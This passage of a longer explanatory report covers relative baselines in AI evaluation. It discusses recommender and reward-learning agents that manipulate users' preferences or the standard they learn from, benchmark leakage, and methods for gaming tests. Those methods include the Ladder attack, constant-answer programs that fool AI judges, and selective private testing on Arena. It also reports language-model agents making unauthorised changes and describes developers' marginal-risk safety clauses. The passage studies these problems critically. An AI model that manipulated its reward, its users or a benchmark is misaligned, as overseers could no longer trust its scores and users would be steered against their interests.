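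Users' tastes still drifted because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. The recommenders had lost the incentive to change tastes but still influenced them, which is why Farquhar and colleagues limit their safety claim to stable variables.

The score can also be hard to measure. Suppose today's recommendation makes a user more loyal, and loyalty affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes. The score should include the direct effect but not the effect through tastes. To calculate it, the designer needs to know how often the user would click if they had become more loyal but their tastes had developed as if they hadn't. A randomised trial can vary which recommendation people see, but it can't produce a user with that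 combination of loyalty and tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step.

A designer can calculate the values to fill in for Z in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions. A poor estimate makes the score less accurate but does not restore the incentive to manipulate Z, as long as the values do not depend on the agent's action. The designer must also decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. If the designer overlooks one, the agent may still gain by manipulating it.

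### Agents that learn their own goal

An agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it may be able to change the standard by which its designer judges it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to choose. Becoming a banker would earn 10 points and becoming a doctor 1, but only the career the parent names will count. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

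Such a learning process is riggable, meaning the reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on how it behaves. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same whatever the agent does. An uninfluenceable process meets the stricter condition that facts about the world determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal it. The process would be uninfluenceable if the parents were certain to agree.

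An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. White and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side under either rule, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

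Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the goal on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They use the example of an agent whose goal is whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own reward. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead what someone would have written had nobody turned it on, because its own message is not evidence of what that person would have written.

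They tested the remedy in a small grid where each move took 0.1 points off the agent's score. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever she would have said. The ordinary agent's goal was whatever answer it got from the first parent it asked. The table gives each agent's average score, counting the mother's answer as correct.

| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
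|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, although it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and went for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers scored both agents by the standard that only it was pursuing. Still, when both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent did better by its own measure if it never asked. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it expected 4.9 points for taking the money.

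The remedy makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. As with a frozen baseline, designers who protect the standard from the agent's influence risk being stuck with a poor one.

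### People whose preferences change

People's preferences also change as they use AI systems, which raises the question of whether their earlier or later judgement should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparison with inaction. A system influences someone's preferences if it changes the probabilities of how they develop, compared with doing nothing.

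In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates them at first, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment has a positive total from the third step, so it converts him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases. One scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system, much as Farquhar and colleagues' method does. If Bob would have kept hating conspiracy theories, the system no longer gains by converting him.

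The same objective does worse with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would not pursue it without encouragement. He would come to hate being a poet, but the objective scores outcomes by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of fulfilling his original ambition. Carroll and colleagues still call this an incentive, because they use the word whenever every optimal policy influences preferences. Everitt and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring the change itself to be useful to the agent.

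A stricter objective forbids the system from influencing preferences at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy under this objective was to do nothing. The objective would also remove much of the value of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is partly to change people.

Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed a condition that allows some influence. Under every set of preferences θ that the person might come to have, the system's policy π must do at least as well as inaction:

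EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

EU_θ is the expected value of the outcome as judged by preferences θ. The condition is like using Marklund and colleagues' baseline value as a floor, but with a separate floor for each set of preferences. A tutor could change a student's outlook if the student would approve both before and after the change. But when the two sets of preferences conflict as sharply as Bob's do, inaction may be the only option that meets the condition. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Comparing with inaction can show that a system changed someone, but people still have to judge whether the change was good.

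### Evidence from language-model agents

The experiments with these methods used grid worlds and small simulations. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 tests of the three side-effect baselines on language-model agents, although such tests may exist.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a related problem in 11 language models that carried out 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. Such changes were only slightly less common in runs that achieved the user's goal, at 12.8%. The rate of unauthorised changes was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others.

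This benchmark compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised, not with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An inaction penalty alone may not distinguish an email sent to the right person from one sent to the wrong person, because both depart from a world in which the agent sends nothing. Checking authorisation does distinguish them, but someone has to specify what is authorised for every task. An inaction baseline avoids that work, but to calculate an email's effects beyond the mailbox, the designer would have to predict what people would have done if it had never arrived.

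## Hidden and rotating reference sets

An agent that cannot affect its comparator can still learn the test. In the minutes-saved example, the vendor can tune the assistant to the fifty tasks that the employer always times. The employer can guard against this by keeping the list of tasks secret or changing it every month.

### How a fixed test leaks

Test items can enter an agent's training data without any intent to cheat, because language models train on text from the web, where people post test questions with the answers. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It scores 100% on that fifth and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall. It looks 8 points better than an older model that also answers 60% but never saw the questions.

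Scores can give a test away too, even if nobody ever sees a question. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best model will look about 4 points better than it is. With 10,000 questions, the excess shrinks to about 1.3 points. It also shrinks if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, because their scores then rise and fall together.

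A developer who uses old scores to build the next attempt can gain more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions and keeps the sets that score above 50%. The attacker then builds a final submission by taking the majority answer to each question among the kept sets. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on the scored questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores on a test of 1,000 questions. On new questions, all of these submissions would score about 50%.

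| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

For k submissions and n questions, Blum and Hardt proved that the attacker's false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

### Limiting what each score reveals

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, divides each test into two parts. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part. Scores on the other part decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores remain open to the attack. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit.

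Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, limits what contestants learn from each submission. It works with the loss, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size η and then does the following for each contestant:

1. Start with no best loss on record.
2. Calculate the loss of each new submission on the hidden items.
3. If it is lower than the recorded best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, record it as the new best and report it.
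4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With η = 0.01, a contestant might see the following.

| Submission | Loss on the hidden items | Loss needed for a new score | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.302 | Any | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.295 | Below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.284 | Below 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.275 | Below 0.27 | 0.28 |

The second and fourth submissions were slightly better than the recorded best, but the contestant does not find out. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, the reported figure can improve only about 1/η times, or 100 times here. Every other submission returns a number the contestant already had. Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n hidden items, the error in the reported best loss grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 hidden items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies this bound by 1.1, whereas it multiplies √(k/n)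 by 10.

A fixed step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically, reporting a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring soon became very misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Contestants had barely overfitted, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, not that it would have improved this one.

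The protection weakens if one person has many accounts, because each account gets its own series of scores. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each contestant, which does not require knowing who owns each account.

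*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar idea to research, called the reusable holdout. An analyst works freely on the training data and asks the holder of a hidden set to check each result. If the result is about the same on both sets, the analyst learns only that it holds up. If the two differ, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The hidden set can then support a number of checks that grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of failed checks stays within a limit that grows with the square of its size.

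### Less overfitting than theory allows

In practice, people have reused tests for years with less damage than the attack would suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after nearly a decade of heavy use. They took pictures from the same sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The table shows four ImageNet models, from weakest to strongest.

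| Model | Original test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. If reuse had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most old scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

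The comparison between models therefore still held on the new test, but their accuracy was lower. PNASNet would have met a floor of 80% accuracy on the original test and missed it on the new one, even though Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two tests the same.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder items by using Kaggle's two-part tests, whose items are normally split at random. Across 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions, they found little sign that contestants had overfitted to the public part. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The contests with large gaps mostly had very small tests or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

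Kaggle's contestants knew that a hidden part would decide the prize, so they had reason not to chase small gains on the public part. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, that researchers who adopt a new model only when it clearly beats the old best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. Neither explanation applies to a developer who gains from the public score itself.

These studies also provide little evidence about memorised questions. Image classifiers of that period learned from a fixed set of pictures that excluded the test, so they could overfit to it only through scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for memorisation in language models by writing more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K, while the leading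 models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K problems, a possible sign of memorisation, tended to drop more. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) cites a growing body of work documenting contamination in tests of language models.

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, asks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) why benchmarks worked at all. According to the summary printed by Agenda Bookshop, he finds that their main scientific product is the ranking of models rather than the measurement of each one. The ImageNet replication fits this view. But a ranking stays correct despite leakage only if every model gains from it about equally. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model may have seen a test that its rival has not, which would make the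 ranking wrong as well.

### Known judges and known opponents

Hiding the questions does not help if the agent can exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program that answered every question with the same irrelevant text, without access to the test questions, could get a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, two tests with an AI judge. The best verified result from a genuine model on AlpacaEval at the time was 57.5%. Other high scores on these tests may be legitimate, but a high win rate alone cannot rule out cheating. A floor on human ratings of a random sample of answers would have caught the program, because a person reading a few of them would have seen that they were worthless.

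Both tests also compare every answer with one from the same older model. A developer who knows which model that is can train a new model to beat it without making the new model better in general. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats an opponent who always chooses rock but loses to one who always chooses scissors. A varied set of comparison models makes it harder to win without improving in general.

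Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses many opponents and human judges. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Since visitors write new questions every day, no developer can know them in advance. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On Arena's scale, a model with a lead of d points over another should win a share of

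1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

### The dispute over private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these votes and 243 models, and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, just as picking the best of the 100 equal models does.

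Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the first gap was within the margin of error. That is correct, since with margins this wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores benefits from this kind of error.

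The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports the operators on the part due to chance. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equal versions would look about 13 points too good. With 1,000 votes, it would look about 22 points too good. Both figures are far below 100 points, but errors of this size can still matter where several models are within 20 points of each other.

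The rest of the simulated gain comes from real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note disputing the simulation, argues that these differences should not count as bias because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. The Decoder reports that the operators also called it good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This defence works if the version that Arena's visitors prefer is also better for other users. If it only suits those visitors, the company has fitted its model to the test, even though it saw none of the questions in advance.

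Llama 4 shows how far the tested version of a model can differ from the released one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They added the released version to the leaderboard separately and said they would tighten their rules.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this. Arena adopted neither proposal in its reply. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let any developer test several versions before release and receive the results privately. A model tested this way has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after release.

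New votes correct for luck in the old ones because the company chose its version before the new votes came in. If luck in 3,000 old votes raised a model's score by 11 points, averaging them with 2,000 new votes would leave the score about 7 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the excess. Neither method would remove the advantage of a version chosen for its appeal to Arena's visitors.

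### Rotation and anchor items

Replacing the items limits how long a leak can help. LiveBench, a test of language models, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, so a model cannot have learned the new questions from older training data. But rotation makes editions hard to compare, for much the same reason as re-basing does. If a model scores 70% on one edition and its successor scores 63% on the next, the successor may be worse or the questions may be harder. The ImageNet replication suggests that careful writing will not solve this, because scores on two tests built by the same method differed by more than ten points.

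Organisers of school examinations solve this problem by repeating some items, called anchor items, in consecutive editions. They often use a model from item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the candidate's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Suppose the second edition has 100 anchor items and 400 new ones. For simplicity, all the anchors have difficulty 0 and all the new items are equally hard.

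| | Anchor items | New items | Whole second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 54% (estimated) | 57% (estimated) |
| New model | 75% | 60% | 63% |

The anchor scores give the old model an ability of 0.85 and the new one 1.10. Since the new model got 60% of the new items right, their difficulty must be 0.69. The old model would then have answered about 54% of them correctly. The new model is therefore better, although its overall score of 63% is lower than the old model's 70% on the first edition.

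This conclusion is only as reliable as the anchors. With 100 anchors, a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. Anchors are also exposed for longer than other items, so they are the most likely to leak. If the new model had memorised them, its high anchor score would make the new items look harder than they are, and its adjusted score would be too high.

Organisers can limit this by keeping anchors secret and replacing a few at a time, so that each edition overlaps with the one before. But each link between editions adds its own error. If these errors are independent, the total after twelve monthly links is about 3.5 times the error of a single link. Leaks that all bias results in the same direction would add up faster.

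With AI systems, a simpler option is to run the old model on the new edition, which makes every item a shared item. This works only while the old model remains available, so developers who plan to compare editions should keep unchanged copies of a few old models.

Arena has a similar problem with its opponents. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that never met if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they had officially retired only 47. Removing many old models can break these chains or leave them dependent on votes from when visitors asked different questions. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

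Some test makers go further than replacing items and collect new ones that the latest models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as models improve. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarises a proof by Hardt's group that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds.

### Hiding which skills the test covers

Developers can also exploit a test by training only for the kinds of task it contains. Truong and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, and trains the model it expects to score best.

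If the evaluator always uses a known set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Truong and colleagues therefore propose drawing the tasks at random and in secret. Suppose ten skills matter equally, but the evaluator has a way to test only four of them. A developer who knows which four will neglect the other six, but one who thinks any of the ten might come up will train for all of them, even the six that the evaluator can't test.

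The loss to society from such a test is at most

4B × TV(μ, π̃),

where μ is the true importance of each task, π̃ is the developer's belief about how likely each is to appear, and B is the widest range of scores on any task. TV is the total variation distance. If scores run from 0 to 1, the guarantee says nothing once the distance exceeds 0.25. The scheme also depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only four skills will train for those four.

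Repeated testing makes that guess easier. If the evaluator reveals k of |F| possible tasks in each of t rounds, the bound under a starting belief that matches society's needs becomes

4B × kt / (kt + |F|).

With 400 possible tasks and B = 1, revealing 4 tasks a round brings this to 0.36 after ten rounds. Revealing 32 a round brings it to 1.8, which is too large to guarantee anything. But scores based on fewer tasks are noisier, because the variance of a score based on k tasks is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between task scores.

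A developer can still learn the range of tasks a test covers when new items are drawn from that same range. The evaluator therefore has to find out what the test is missing, for example from users' reports of failures, and change the mix of tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of this process with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the mix. With correction, it rose at first and then fell, and faster correction kept it lower.

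If ρ is the rate of correction, the number of tasks that best balances noise against leakage is roughly σ√(ρ|F|), provided that ρ|F| is large compared with σ². An evaluator who corrects the mix faster can therefore reveal more. Truong and colleagues note that many benchmarks publish every task and update rarely, which is the opposite of what their model recommends. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated developers, so it does not show how real companies would respond. Adding tasks is also slow in practice. HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

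### What secrecy leaves open

A developer can train a model for a familiar type of question without seeing any of the hidden questions. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0 to 70%, their models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the models would have gained as much with human voters. The result still shows that training on one type of question can improve performance on that type far more than on others.

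Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" in 2024. They proposed giving every model the same practice on the type of task before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how well a model does after practice, which may not be what a buyer needs to know.

Some developers also see more of a hidden test than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every test question sent to that model, so the questions are secret from the company only until then. According to Singh and colleagues, companies that connect their own models to Arena can collect all the questions sent to those models, whereas others can often request only 20% of the data involving theirs. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

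Arena disputed the paper's figures on access and gave open models a share of 40.9%. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from other open models, and the two groups together come to 38.6%. A company that sees a fifth of the questions has the same advantage under either figure.

If the developer agrees to hand over the model, an evaluator can prevent this by running it on computers that the developer cannot monitor. Otherwise, the safest course is to assume that the developer knows every question after its first use.

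Finally, outsiders cannot correct mistakes in items they cannot see. If 5% of the answers in a hidden key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a model that shares some of the key's mistakes can score higher. Outsiders can also miss faults in how the organisers built the test. In the Kaggle study, a contest about detecting surfaces with a robot had a large gap between public and private scores, and Roelofs and colleagues had to ask the organisers to learn that the two parts were not a random split. Publishing each edition when it is retired would let other people find such faults, but only after its scores had been used.

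## Combining the safeguards, and relative standards in AI safety rules

In the minutes-saved example, unaided times rose from 60 minutes to 75 in a year and aided times rose from 45 to 50, so the live score rose from 15 to 25. Suppose the employer now applies all four safeguards. A similar office that never had the assistant also took 60 minutes at launch and now takes 58. The employer times both offices on fresh tasks that the vendor has never seen. Staff with the assistant take 56 minutes, and the other office again takes 58.

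| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live comparison | 75 − 50 | 25 minutes saved |
| Frozen baseline | 60 − 50 | 10 minutes saved |
| Floor of 48 aided minutes | 50 − 48 | Missed by 2 minutes |
| Unexposed office, old tasks | 58 − 50 | 8 minutes saved |
| Unexposed office, fresh tasks | 58 − 56 | 2 minutes saved |

The frozen baseline shows that aided staff have lost 5 of the 15 minutes they gained at launch, but not how much of the remaining 10 is due to the assistant. The other office became 2 minutes faster without the assistant, perhaps because of new software, so 2 of those 10 minutes are probably drift. Both offices started at 60 minutes, but unaided staff in the assistant's office are now 17 minutes slower than staff in the other office, and lost practice is a likely cause.

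The fresh tasks take aided staff 6 minutes longer than the old ones but take staff in the other office no longer. The fresh tasks are therefore probably no harder, and the 6-minute difference comes from tuning the assistant to the fifty known tasks. The live score of 25 minutes then consists of 17 from slower unaided staff, 6 from tuning to the known tasks, and 2 from a gain that carries over to new work.

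The floor matters because, if customers need an answer within 48 minutes, a slower service fails them however well the assistant compares with anything else. On the fresh tasks, aided staff miss the limit by 8 minutes instead of 2.

The employer still cannot tell whether the assistant saves less time on unfamiliar tasks than it did at launch, because nobody timed those tasks then. The assistant may have saved only 2 minutes on them from the start.

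### Where the safeguards conflict

A frozen baseline is valid only for the tasks it was measured on, so the employer cannot reuse it for new ones. If fresh tasks take 56 minutes and the old baseline was 60, the apparent saving is 4 minutes, but part of that could come from the new tasks being easier. The employer can instead freeze the procedure, including where the tasks come from and who times them, and have the other office complete every new set. Anchor items, which are repeated across sets, can also link one set to the next, though the vendor has longer to learn them.

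Hidden tasks are hard to contest. If the employer withholds payment because of a secret test, the vendor may object that some tasks were unsuitable or that staff lacked the files they needed. The vendor cannot check this without seeing the tasks, which would then no longer be secret. The employer could let an independent arbitrator inspect the tasks, or release each set after scoring and allow appeals before making the payment final. Appeals matter most when there is a floor, because one bad task can turn a pass into a fail but would change a proportional bonus only slightly.

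Removing false gains also leaves a smaller number to measure. Suppose the times for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If each office completes 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 minutes.

A saving of 25 minutes is clearly more than chance, but a saving of 2 minutes could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 minute would require each office to complete 800 fresh tasks. A remote office adds error that more tasks will not remove, because a bad month there slows every task.

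The floor applies only to the aided times, which have a standard error of 2.8 minutes. The 2-minute miss on the old tasks could therefore be chance, but the 8-minute miss on the fresh tasks probably is not.

A floor can also divert effort from work that would have produced a larger gain. Suppose half the tasks are simple and half complex, and the other office takes 40 minutes on a simple task and 76 on a complex one. The vendor has one version of the assistant that takes 20 and 74 minutes, and another that takes 32 and 68. The first saves 11 minutes per task on average and the second saves 8. If the employer limits complex tasks to 70 minutes, the vendor must supply the second version, and staff save 3 fewer minutes per task on average. This is worthwhile if late complex work does serious harm, but the employer should know the size of the loss before setting the limit.

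### Marginal risk

AI developers apply relative standards to danger as well as to performance. Engineers in older safety-critical industries usually compare the risk left after precautions with a set limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance among AI organisations on marginal risk instead:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the chosen baseline.

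The baseline may be an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. The same model can therefore add a lot of risk compared with the world of 2021 but none compared with a rival's model released last week.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a marginal-risk clause in its rules for preventing severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

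- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. A careless rival can move the clause's comparator because it is not frozen. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%. The last condition would allow OpenAI to block as few as 51%, and even fewer if the rival weakened its safeguards again. The first condition may prevent this, but it measures any increase in risk from a level the rival has already raised. Neither condition sets an absolute floor.

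The last condition prevents a downward spiral among developers who all follow the same rule, since none may go below another. But the least careful developer outside the group sets the lower limit for everyone else.

Rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not use this clause, because its safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" in every assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not apply the three conditions to that step.

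Developers may find it difficult to confirm what their rivals do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It had held to its own standard in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for others, at what it called a real competitive cost.

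Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved towards relative standards in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic may also argue that its models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

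If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This lets readers see the absolute risk, but a high absolute risk does not automatically stop a release.

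Some requirements are still fixed. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to block such requests. That first version is a frozen comparator, so rivals cannot lower the standard. But the commitment does not limit risk itself, because filters of constant strength may allow more harm as attackers improve.

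Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on competitors, covering models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Neither commitment applies when several developers are equally advanced and one is careless, which may be when competition makes caution hardest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to.

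### When small contributions add up

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding capabilities that are already available protects no one. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers refused by one developer can use the rival's model instead, and only honest users lose access. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause alone, developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

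This argument is weaker if the rival's model has safeguards that sometimes work. Suppose ten developers offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each one's safeguards. An attacker who tries all ten succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

If one developer withdraws its model, the total risk falls from 65% to 61%, so each developer can correctly claim that its model adds only about 4 percentage points. The ten contributions sum to 39 points, although the models together create the whole 65% risk. Nobody counts the remaining 26 points, because each developer treats the other nine models as given. In reality, the same trick often works on several models, which would make the total risk smaller and each extra model more redundant.

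Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a rule permits any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points over what is already available. Ten successive releases can then raise it by 20 points without breaking the rule, much as repeatedly resetting the reference policy lets a trained model drift far from the first one. If the rule instead allowed 2 points over a fixed starting level, the first 2-point increase would use up the whole allowance.

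The timing of a comparison matters most for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing them with the best closed models and giving the most scrutiny to those that exceed them. But it warns that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm may follow, because others can fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. It advises developers to test again after any material change, such as new tools. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one, so two models that are equally dangerous at release may not be equally dangerous a year later.

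### Thresholds tied to a past year

Both companies also define some dangerous capabilities by comparison with a past period.

| Company | Capability that crosses the threshold | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | As useful as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers' baseline in 2024 |
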